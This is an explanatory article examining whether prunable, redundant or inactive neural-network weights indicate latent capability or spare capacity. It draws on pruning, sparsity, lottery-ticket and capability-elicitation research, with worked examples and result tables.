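# Do Prunable and Underused Neural Network Weights Signal Hidden Capability?

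## What compression shows and what headroom could mean

Neural network compression makes a trained network smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it, while keeping most of its performance. Engineers routinely delete a large share of a network's weights, or store them at much lower precision, with little change in test scores. Some people infer from this that the networks have headroom, meaning ability that nobody has yet seen or that a developer could gain quickly. Whether compression supports that conclusion depends on what the deleted weights were doing and on which of several meanings of "headroom" is intended.

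A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

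Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is later training on a narrower set of examples or rewards. Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Almost every claim that compression does no harm is a claim about benchmark scores.

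Pruning deletes weights, neurons or whole layers. The usual method is to remove the weights that seem to matter least, often those closest to zero, retrain the rest to recover lost performance, and repeat. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. A four-bit copy of a 16-bit network takes about a quarter of the memory, but it rounds each weight heavily because four bits can distinguish at most 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, and the two need not share any weights.

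### From removable weights to hidden ability

The inference from compression to headroom rarely appears in full. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. Engineers can remove much of a trained network without measured loss.
2. So those weights did no needed work.
3. So the network has headroom.
4. So its ability could rise suddenly, without a large new training run.

The undated page *Neural Net Sparsity*, on the writer Gwern's website, starts from the same premise as the hidden-capability argument but doesn't reach the same conclusion. It says that networks have "orders of magnitude more parameters than necessary" for their tasks, and concludes that once any network reaches some level of performance, someone can probably build a much smaller or faster one that matches it. This implies nothing about whether a network could reach a higher level.

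The opening premise has plenty of support, including language models that keep their scores on some tests after losing up to half their layers. Its weakness is the word "measured". Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues asked in *Lost in Pruning* whether equal test accuracy is enough to call a pruned network as good as the original, and DeepSeek-AI's figures suggest how much the choice of test can matter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After pretraining, Flash scores 88.7 and Pro 90.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On Simple-QA verified, which asks for short facts from memory, they score 30.1 and 55.2. DeepSeek-AI trained Flash separately rather than pruning it from Pro, but someone who saw only the MMLU scores might well conclude that four fifths of Pro's weights contributed almost nothing.

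Even if pruning causes no loss in performance, the removed weights may still have been doing work, because a network can spread the same work over many neurons. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found that any random subset of a layer's neurons closely resembles the whole layer once it exceeds a threshold size. If half the layer is above that threshold, an engineer can remove either half, but not both. Whether a group of weights is removable therefore depends on which other weights remain. Retraining after pruning makes it even harder to tell what the deleted weights did, since the remaining weights may take over their work.

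### Four meanings of headroom

Whether unneeded weights imply headroom is harder to assess, because "headroom" can mean at least four different things, and an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

Redundancy is the extent to which engineers can remove weights, or store them at lower precision, without a measured loss on a stated test. To measure it, they compress the network, rerun the test, and compare the scores, which gives evidence about what the network already does.

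A network has spare capacity if, at its present size, it could learn more with further training. Deleting weights cannot establish this. An experiment could do so by training the network on something new without adding weights, then checking that it learned the new thing and kept the old. Redundancy can supply the room for this learning. In *Squeeze-Release*, Denkin, Åkerholm and colleagues (2026) rewrite a pruned network as a smaller one that computes the same function, up to rounding. They then fill the zeros left inside it with small random values so that training can use those positions again. Their aim is to find more to prune in the next round, not to teach new skills. But the procedure does treat a zeroed position as a place where training could put something, not as one where something is already hidden.

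Latent capability is ability that a model's weights already support but that ordinary use does not show. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn out such abilities "sometimes long after initial release". A large gain from a change too small to have taught the skill is good evidence of latent capability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and other researchers have trained as few as 13. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes. That seems too little to store a complex skill, so most of the skill was presumably already in the other weights.

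*Bits That Count* makes this reasoning measurable with excess description length, which is roughly the number of bits of generalizable information that a model takes in during training. Bringing out an existing ability needs orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example unlock a large fraction of the model's best performance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) supplies the formal definitions and proofs. This evidence comes from adding small amounts of information, not from pruning. Whether a network passes this test is a separate question from whether it can lose, say, half its weights without harm.

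Finally, "headroom" may mean only that a model could perform equally well with less memory, time or electricity. The evidence for this comes from comparing resource use at equal scores. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a penalty that pushes neurons' outputs toward zero, and wrote software that skips the zeros. Their 2-billion-weight model processed text 20.5% faster than an ordinary one and used 17% less energy per token. It averaged 48.8% on seven reasoning tasks, against 49.1% for the ordinary model. Such savings do not make a single pass through the network more capable, but they can change how many people use a model or how long they let it run on a problem.

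The four-step inference starts from redundancy and ends with a sudden rise in capability without a large training run. That conclusion requires either latent capability or spare capacity that training can fill with very little compute. The compression experiments do not show that redundancy implies either one.

### A neuron and its copy

A network small enough to work by hand makes the gap plain. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) and one output:

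h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + 6h₂

For the inputs 5 and 3, h₁ is 8, h₂ is 2 and the output is 20. Now add a third hidden neuron, h₃, with the same incoming weights as h₂, and give each of the twins half of the old outgoing weight:

y = h₁ + 3h₂ + 3h₃

Since h₃ always equals h₂, the output is the same as before for every input. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced this operation in *Net2Net* (2015) as a way to enlarge a trained network without changing its output. According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), it works for any activation function, not just ReLU, and any split of the outgoing weight, as long as the parts add up to the original weight.

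Reversing this widening prunes the network. Deleting h₃ alone lowers the output for 5 and 3 from 20 to 14, so the copy was contributing to the output. Doubling the outgoing weight of h₂ from 3 to 6 then restores the original function exactly. The pruned network has lost three of its nine weights, and no test of its outputs could detect the change.

This is perfect redundancy. Did the deleted copy hold any unseen ability? It did not: the wide network and the narrow one give the same answer to every input, so no prompt could draw anything from the first that the second lacks. The copy could, however, have learned something. Training might have changed its incoming weights to −1 and 1, which makes h₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and raised both of the halved outgoing weights to 6. The output would then be

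y = h₁ + 6|x₁ − x₂|

and the network would respond to a difference between its inputs in either direction, where before it responded only when x₁ was the larger. For the inputs 3 and 5 the old network outputs 8 and the new one 20. No choice of weights lets two hidden neurons of this kind compute that function. So the third neuron was real spare capacity, and it contained nothing of the new function until training put it there.

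Training cannot use the added capacity while the copied units are identical. Units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same updates, so they stay identical. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, unless the training method already introduces randomness. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) does the same when widening language models.

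At a realistic scale, Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier in which most layers had 30% of their usual weights, widened it to standard size by copying, and then kept training it. A network widened this way at first performs the same as the small one. With more training, theirs reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch, and in less time. The added weights made higher accuracy possible, but the network needed further training to achieve it.

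Trained networks seldom contain exact duplicates, and such a small example cannot show how much latent capability a real model has. It does show that a highly prunable network can have no latent capability. Prunability therefore does not logically imply latent capability, and a claim that a model has it needs separate evidence.

### Idle for now and never needed

Activation sparsity can also make networks seem to leave their weights unused. In many networks, most neurons output zero or nearly zero on any one input, though the pattern of zeros changes with the input, as Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) stress in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. The sparsity is most striking in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a large language model's weights. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of the outputs there are zero in Nemotron-H,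 a model with 8 billion weights. In a 1.5-billion-weight model that Cetin and colleagues trained with a sparsity penalty, an average of 29 of the 5,632 feed-forward neurons in a layer fire for a given token. Its accuracy is 46.2%, against 46.4% without the penalty.

Those figures are a snapshot, and different tokens activate different neurons, so a neuron that is inactive for one token isn't necessarily wasted. On a test of factual recall, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of inactive neurons stayed inactive across all the examples, and it therefore recommends caution in pruning. In the model of Cetin and colleagues, fragments of web addresses such as "gov" activate very few neurons, while "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate many. Software that exploits activation sparsity skips an inactive neuron for the current token but, as *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) points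 out, keeps its weights for later use, whereas pruning removes them permanently.

Even temporary skipping has a limit. Szatkowski and colleagues measured "critical sparsity", the largest share of a model's activations they could set to zero while keeping 99% of its accuracy. It tended to rise with model size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, which fits the idea that larger models are more redundant. It also varied substantially between tasks, so a level that is safe for one task may be harmful for another.

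Mixture-of-experts models are designed to leave many of their weights unused for any given token. They divide a layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each such layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one expert that every token uses and 384 others, of which the router picks six. Each token therefore uses 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights, or about 3%. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* uses 4 of 128 experts per token, and 6 billion of its 119 billion weights. Other tokens use the remaining 97% of DeepSeek's weights, so those weights are not a reserve of untapped ability. DeepSeek-AI also balances the load across experts during training, which makes it less likely that any expert stays permanently unused.

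*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-weight model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and diverse sample of text. The study suggests that either nothing can activate these neurons or they respond to patterns so rare that the sample contained none. They are safe to call unneeded only if nothing can activate them, and they would then be the best natural candidates for spare capacity.

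Cetin and colleagues tried to put such neurons to use. In their 1.5-billion-weight model, over 30% of feed-forward neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated during a training step of about a million tokens. When they trained the model again, mixing fresh noise into the weights of dead neurons after every step, almost none stayed dead. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 46.2% to 46.6%, though the training run covered just 30 billion tokens and the revived neurons might have helped more in a longer one.

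## Image classifiers that survive losing most of their weights

Much of the evidence that networks can work without most of their weights comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. These networks are small enough for researchers to train dozens of copies, prune them by different amounts and compare the results picture by picture. The comparisons support the claim that researchers can remove most weights with little loss of accuracy on the standard test, but they also suggest that the removed weights had some effect.

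### Choosing which weights to delete

Magnitude pruning, the simplest rule, deletes the weights closest to zero. A weight multiplies its input, so a small one usually adds little to the neuron's weighted sum. But it can matter a great deal if its input is large or later layers amplify its effect. According to *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, magnitude pruning often eliminates the wrong weights, because small ones can be necessary for low error.

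Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, ranked weights by saliency, which is the amount by which the training error would rise if that weight were gone. Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the error again would take too long, so they estimated the rise from the shape of the error around the trained weights. If each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the error E changes by roughly

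δE ≈ Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (the last sum over pairs with i ≠ j)

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error as weight i changes, hᵢᵢ is the curvature, meaning how fast that slope itself changes, and hᵢⱼ describes how two weights interact. This already drops all higher-order terms. If training has reached a minimum of the error, the slopes are zero and the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues then ignored the interactions, which leaves only the curvature terms. Deleting weight k moves it from uₖ to zero, so δuₖ = −uₖ and its saliency is

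sₖ = ½ hₖₖ uₖ²

or half the curvature times the squared weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. Magnitude pruning would delete the first of these and Optimal Brain Damage the second.

The test case was a network that read handwritten digits from zip codes and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by size, and deleting them at random raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same graph. The formula predicted the increase in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that it increasingly underestimated the increase, partly because it ignored interactions between weights, which had begun to matter.

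Twin neurons such as h₂ and h₃, each with an outgoing weight of 3, show how that happens. For the inputs 5 and 3, deleting one twin's outgoing weight lowers the output from 20 to 14. If the error is half the squared difference from 20, this deletion produces an error of 18. The formula therefore predicts an error of 36 for deleting both weights, but the output falls to 8 and the actual error is 72.

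Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in error on the training or test images if they retrained the network after pruning. They had also used saliencies to remove a whole layer, containing half the weights, from an earlier network. Its squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on new ones, but it misread slightly fewer of the new digits than before, so whether the layer seemed dispensable depended on how error was measured.

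### AlexNet and VGG-16 at a tenth of their size

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, applied magnitude pruning to networks tens of thousands of times larger. They mainly tested AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition on the ImageNet photo collection, and the later VGG-16. They used the usual cycle of pruning and retraining, with a separate threshold for each layer. AlexNet shrank from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. VGG-16 shrank from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error rate fell from 31.50% to 31.34%.

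Most of the removed weights came from a few oversized layers. Three layers near AlexNet's output, in which every neuron connects to every input, hold 59 of its 61 million weights. Pruning left 9% of the weights in the two largest of these, compared with 84% in the first layer, which takes the image as input. In VGG-16, a single layer holds 103 million weights, and pruning left 4% of them. Cutting AlexNet's weights ninefold reduced its computation only about threefold.

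Without retraining, Han and colleagues could remove about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy suffered. One round of pruning and retraining raised this to about four fifths, and repeated rounds raised it to eight ninths. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training. Each round started with the surviving weights at their trained values, whereas work on "lottery tickets" resets them to their initial values. Retraining then changed them. In AlexNet's largest layer, almost all weights originally lay within 0.015 of zero, but after pruning and retraining they spread out to about 0.025. Some surviving weights had probably taken over functions of deleted ones, so the fact that the pruned network matched the full network's accuracy is weak evidence that the deleted weights were unused.

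Some deleted weights were idle on the task. In a small digit classifier, the first-layer weights that survived pruning were mostly connected to the center of the image, where the digits in that dataset always appear. Weights connected to the margins were not needed. They would matter if someone moved the digits to a corner, but that does not mean the network could already read digits there, since it was never trained on any in that position.

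### What average accuracy leaves out

Pruning can leave a network's average accuracy unchanged while changing which pictures it classifies correctly. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without pruning and 30 more at each of several pruning levels, so that the result would not depend on a single lucky run. For each of the 50,000 test pictures, they compared the label the unpruned group chose most often with the label each pruned group chose most often. If the two differed, they called the picture a Pruning Identified Exemplar. They also counted how many of the 1,000 classes had accuracy that changed significantly more or less than the overall average.

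| Weights removed | Pictures with a new favorite label | Classes affected unevenly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.68% |
| 30% | 1,819 | 68 | 76.46% |
| 50% | 2,193 | 170 | 75.87% |
| 70% | 3,073 | 372 | 75.02% |
| 90% | 5,136 | 637 | 72.60% |

When half the weights are pruned, average accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on 170 classes changes by more or less than the average. The classes that got worse lost far more accuracy, on average, than the classes that improved gained.

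The picture counts need more caution. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy at 76.65% but also changed the top label of 2,019 pictures. A count of around 2,000 may be close to what rounding and chance produce on their own, so the rise to more than 5,000 at 90% pruning is the stronger evidence.

The affected pictures were unusual. Even the unpruned networks correctly labeled only 39.8% of the pictures affected by 90% pruning, compared with 81.2% of the rest. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 pictures without knowing which were affected. These volunteers judged that 43.6% of the affected pictures required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues infer from this and similar results that large networks spend most of their capacity on rare and atypical cases. That would explain why pruning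 seems to reduce accuracy so little, since a test contains few such cases. But 20% of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate official label, and 59% showed several objects. A pruned network's new answer for these pictures is often no worse than the old one, so part of what networks lose through pruning is probably the quirks of the labeling.

Pruning lowered accuracy more on harder tasks. Hooker and colleagues also tested the networks on distorted ImageNet photos. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 64.1% on brightened photos and from 42.2% to 25.3% on photos with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. On the easy task of telling blond celebrities from dark-haired ones, the networks still scored 91.0% with 99% of their weights removed, down from 94.7%.

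Liebenwein and colleagues measured this dependence on the test. A network's "prune potential" is the largest share of its weights it can lose, with retraining, without its error on a given kind of picture rising by more than half a percentage point. For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the potential was 85.8% on ordinary test pictures and averaged 63.6% across distorted ones. For a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it fell from 98.0% to 80.9%. A WideResNet's potential also started at 98.0% but fell only to 95.7%. Two networks that look equally redundant on the usual test can therefore differ a great deal on another. With enough random noise added to the pictures, a small ResNet's potential dropped to zero, although people could still recognize the objects.

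The deleted weights only partly explain the missing robustness. When Liebenwein and colleagues mixed nine kinds of distortion into both the original training and the retraining, pruned networks kept much more of their accuracy on other distortions. They conclude that pruned networks have enough capacity for the harder pictures if training prepares them for it. However, prune potential still fell sharply for some distortions, and the new distortions belonged to the same broad families as those used in training. Even so, poor performance after pruning does not prove that a network of that size is too small for the job.

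### Copies that multiply with width

Redundancy grows as layers get wider. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard and counted two kinds of dispensable neuron, prunable and redundant. Deleting a prunable neuron doesn't change the network's answers much. A redundant neuron's output equals a weighted sum of the outputs of other neurons in its layer. A neuron that duplicates another is not always prunable, because deleting it can still harm the network's performance, as it did with the twin neurons.

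To estimate prunability, Casper and colleagues deleted neurons at random until a fifth of the test labels changed, which is a generous threshold. In nearly every experiment, doubling the network's width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Changing only the spread of the random starting weights shifted the balance between prunable and redundant units, so a network's prunability depends partly on how its weights were initialized.

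They also trained networks on pictures with random labels. The networks of standard width and above memorized at least 99% of the training labels, and the number of dispensable neurons grew in them as well. A network that memorizes random labels learns nothing about how to label a new picture, so its dispensable neurons cannot be a sign of some broader hidden ability.

Dispensable neurons may still be useful collectively. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found that when the last hidden layer is wide enough, its neurons split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. Beyond a critical width, the number of groups rises in proportion to the width. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) calls the groups "clones" and explains that the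 network in effect averages over them, which is more accurate than using one noisy copy. The network can therefore easily spare a single clone, even though each adds a little accuracy. According to Doimo and colleagues, clones form only if the network fits its training data perfectly and training includes regularization, meaning some pressure against overfitting. Casper and colleagues saw the number of dispensable neurons, a broader class, grow without explicit regularization, so cloning is probably not the only source of such neurons.

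Training seems to spread a task across the extra weights in a wider network, rather than leave them as spares around a core of fixed size. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) pruned the smallest weights from networks that classify digits, without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. At standard width, 43.3% of the weights had to stay. At five times that width, 32.2% had to stay, compared with the 6.0% expected if the same core had sufficed. That 32.2% was about 620,000 weights, more than twice the total in the unpruned standard network. In one family of ResNets, the share hardly changed with width. However, magnitude pruning without retraining is unlikely to find the smallest possible core, so the true core may grow more slowly with width than these figures suggest.

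The threshold effect that Nanda and colleagues observed, in which any large enough random subset of a layer's neurons resembles the whole layer, is consistent with this. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the 2,048 neurons in its next-to-last layer, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons' outputs for a new task. They could discard 90% of the neurons and still reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 50% on CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, and 20% on a task with 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy dropped mainly on a few classes, much as Hooker and colleagues found. When Nanda and colleagues built the network with only eight neurons in that layer, nearly all of them were necessary.

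### Counting directions instead of weights

Width and task difficulty are hard to separate with photographs because nobody knows how large a network ImageNet requires. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing tasks for which the required network size is known. They also counted directions instead of weights. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. In the network with twin neurons, one direction raises one outgoing weight by 1 and lowers the other by 1. Moving along it leaves every output unchanged, even though deleting either weight alone would do damage, so a method that tests weights one at a time misses this kind of redundancy.

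Their measure, the behavioral recovery rank, starts from a trained network with weights θ* and a set P of sample inputs. For any altered weights θ, the behavioral loss is half the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the trained network's:

L(θ) = (1 / 2|P|) Σ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*)‖²

The correct answers play no part in it. Matveev and colleagues compute the curvature of this loss at θ* and sort the directions from the most sharply curved, where a small step changes the outputs most, to the flattest. They then rebuild the network from a reference point θ₀, which is all zeros in their main experiment, by restoring only the part of the trained weights that lies along the top k directions:

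θₖ = θ₀ + Πₖ(θ* − θ₀)

where Πₖ discards everything outside those k directions. The behavioral recovery rank is the smallest k at which the rebuilt network's error on the task comes within a chosen tolerance.

In the main experiment, a "teacher" network with ten hidden neurons and random weights turned ten input numbers into ten outputs. "Student" networks with between three and 20 hidden neurons learned to reproduce those outputs from 2,048 examples, and the researchers repeated everything with five different teachers. Each extra student neuron adds 21 parameters: ten incoming weights, ten outgoing weights and a bias (a constant added to the neuron's sum). A student with ten hidden neurons can in principle copy its teacher exactly, so an eleventh is unnecessary.

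The rank reflected this, rising by an average of 10.8 directions for each neuron added to students narrower than the teacher and by 1.7 in wider students. When Matveev and colleagues estimated the breakpoint from the data instead of assuming it was ten neurons, they got 9.5, so the slowdown was not an artifact of that assumption.

With pruning, by contrast, the number of weights the researchers had to keep went on growing past the teacher's width. This happened with magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and the removal of whole neurons, all without retraining. Part of the gap arose because the remaining weights were not adjusted to compensate for the deletions. When the researchers recalculated the best output weights after each deletion, the size left by neuron removal stopped growing, but the sizes left by the two weight-by-weight methods did not. So pruning can understate redundancy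 as well as overstate it. However, the extra redundancy is hard to turn into a smaller file, because describing a single direction takes as many numbers as the network has weights.

A test score can stay flat because the task is saturated, meaning the network has learned everything it can from the task, or because the network is saturated, meaning it has no room to learn more. For a student network with 20 neurons, the task is saturated but the network is not. This student is highly redundant, but it already reproduces its teacher almost perfectly, so its redundancy does not indicate hidden ability on that task. It might be able to use its unneeded directions to learn a second task, but Matveev and colleagues did not train it on one. A student with five neurons has little spare capacity, even though it still has much of the task left to learn. High prunability on a given test may therefore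 mean only that the test is easy for a network of that size.

Matveev and colleagues trained networks with 26,506 to 152,970 weights to classify handwritten digits. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 95.3% for the narrowest network to about 97% for the wider ones, but the rank, or the number of directions needed for a fixed accuracy, kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of weights. They interpret this as a sign that the wider networks were still using their added capacity. It could also be the spreading that Schoots and colleagues observed, in which the same skill occupies more directions because more are available. In either case, a score that has stopped rising does not show that the added weights are idle.

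The digit result rests on one training run per width and on accuracy targets of at most 92%, about what a classifier with no hidden layers achieves. The leveling-off in the teacher experiment also disappears under strict tolerances, because many directions with tiny effects begin to count. The rank also depends on how a network stores its function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output the same but can change the rank. The largest network in the study has about one ten-millionth as many weights as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nobody can set in advance how many neurons a language model's training text requires, so we don't know whether such a model has saturated its task. Pruned language models tend to lose the most performance on their hardest tasks.

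## Lottery tickets and the subnetworks of untrained networks

A network that works with a tenth of its weights may have needed only that tenth from the start. But when engineers gave a pruned network fresh random weights and trained it again, it usually ended up less accurate than the original. Han and colleagues avoided this by keeping the surviving weights at their trained values. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that the small network can learn the task by itself if its connections start from the random values they had before the large network was trained.

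### Train, prune, reset, repeat

Their hypothesis concerns any dense network (one with no weights removed) that starts from random weights. It holds that the network contains a subnetwork that can match its test accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values, in no more training steps. To put this formally, let θ₀ be the starting weights and let m be a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight deleted. The full network reaches its lowest error on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a. The subnetwork, whose starting weights are m ⊙ θ₀ (each weight multiplied by its mask entry), does so at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which

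j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of weights kept and |θ| the number in the full network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They look for one as follows:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its value in the saved copy.
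5. Train the smaller network and repeat, deleting more weights each round.

They tested this first on Lenet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and then on three networks that classify the CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Network | Weights | Size of the most accurate ticket | Gain over the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 13.5% | 0.3 points |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points |
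| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points |

Lenet's tickets learned fastest at about 21% of full size, reaching their lowest held-out error in 38% fewer steps than the full network. Tickets at 3.6% of full size still matched the full network's accuracy.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. In Lenet, these reinitialized networks fell below the full network's accuracy at 21.1% of the weights, while the tickets did so only at 2.9%. The tickets' accuracy therefore depended on their starting weights as well as their masks. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) offers an explanation based on the order of neurons within a layer, which is arbitrary. A second random network may develop a similar solution with its neurons in a different order, and the mask then has to be rearranged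 to fit it.

Frankle and Carbin found that weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not started unusually close to their final values. The exact starting values also seem to matter little. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) gave all of a layer's surviving weights the same size and kept only their original plus or minus signs, and the small networks they tested trained about as well as the original tickets. A ticket's starting weights make it easier to train, but this doesn't mean it can already do the task before training.

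### Why larger networks need a later starting point

The procedure worked less reliably on larger networks. On VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets at the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) only if they raised the rate gradually from zero at the start of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) then tested the procedure on ImageNet in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. A pruned ResNet-50 reset to its starting weights reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.4% it reached with new random weights.

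To find out why, they trained two copies of a network from identical weights but showed them the training pictures in different random orders. They then blended the two trained networks weight by weight, in varying proportions α, and measured how much worse the worst blend was than the two networks themselves:

instability = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where E is the error and W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of trained weights. If the instability is close to zero, the order of the pictures has made no important difference to where training ends up. This was true of Lenet from the first step. For the larger networks, the blends did no better than guessing, so their starting weights had not yet settled which solution they would reach.

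At high levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable by this measure. ResNet-50's subnetworks became stable after about five passes through the training images, 5.5% of the way through training. When Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values at that point, which they call rewinding, the pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy. Stability and accuracy occurred together, but this does not prove that one causes the other.

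Rewinding weakens the idea that a ticket is present from the beginning, because it returns the weights to a point in training when they have already learned something. Frankle and colleagues therefore call these subnetworks "matching" instead of "winning tickets". The mask also comes from fully trained networks, so the procedure identifies a good subnetwork only after training.

### Subnetworks that work without weight training

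Zhou and colleagues noticed that most of the weights their procedure deleted had already been moving toward zero during training. Setting these weights to zero completed that movement and usually gave better results than freezing them at their starting values. They concluded that masking, which sets selected weights to zero, is itself a form of training. To test this, they applied a mask from a trained network to the same network's untrained weights. The masked network classified nearly 40% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With a better rule for choosing the mask, and with all weights in a layer set to the same size, they reached 86% on digits and 41% on CIFAR-10.

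Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for such masks directly. They never changed a weight. Instead they gave each weight w a score s, and at every step the network used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch of pictures they adjusted all the scores, including those of the unused weights, by the rule

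s ← s − α (∂L/∂I) Z w

Here Z is the output of the neuron the weight comes from, I is the input of the neuron it leads to, ∂L/∂I is how fast the loss L (the error that training is meant to reduce) changes with that input, and α is now the step size. Ordinary training would change the weight itself by −α(∂L/∂I)Z, so the two rules differ only by the factor w. The search took 100 passes through the training data, as did the ordinary training runs.

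In a random Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights, the search found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that scored 73.3% on ImageNet. A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights scores the same, and the full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% after ordinary training. The random weights all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. With weights drawn from the usual bell-shaped distribution, the subnetwork scored only 67.95%.

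Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that any sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork as good as a trained one. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this. The result applies to any target network of ReLU neurons whose weights are not too large, and to any error tolerance ε. With high probability, a random network that is twice as deep as the target and sufficiently wide contains a subnetwork whose output stays within ε of the target's for every input up to a fixed size. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with 1/ε, and the number of weights in the subnetwork is within a constant factor of the number in the target.

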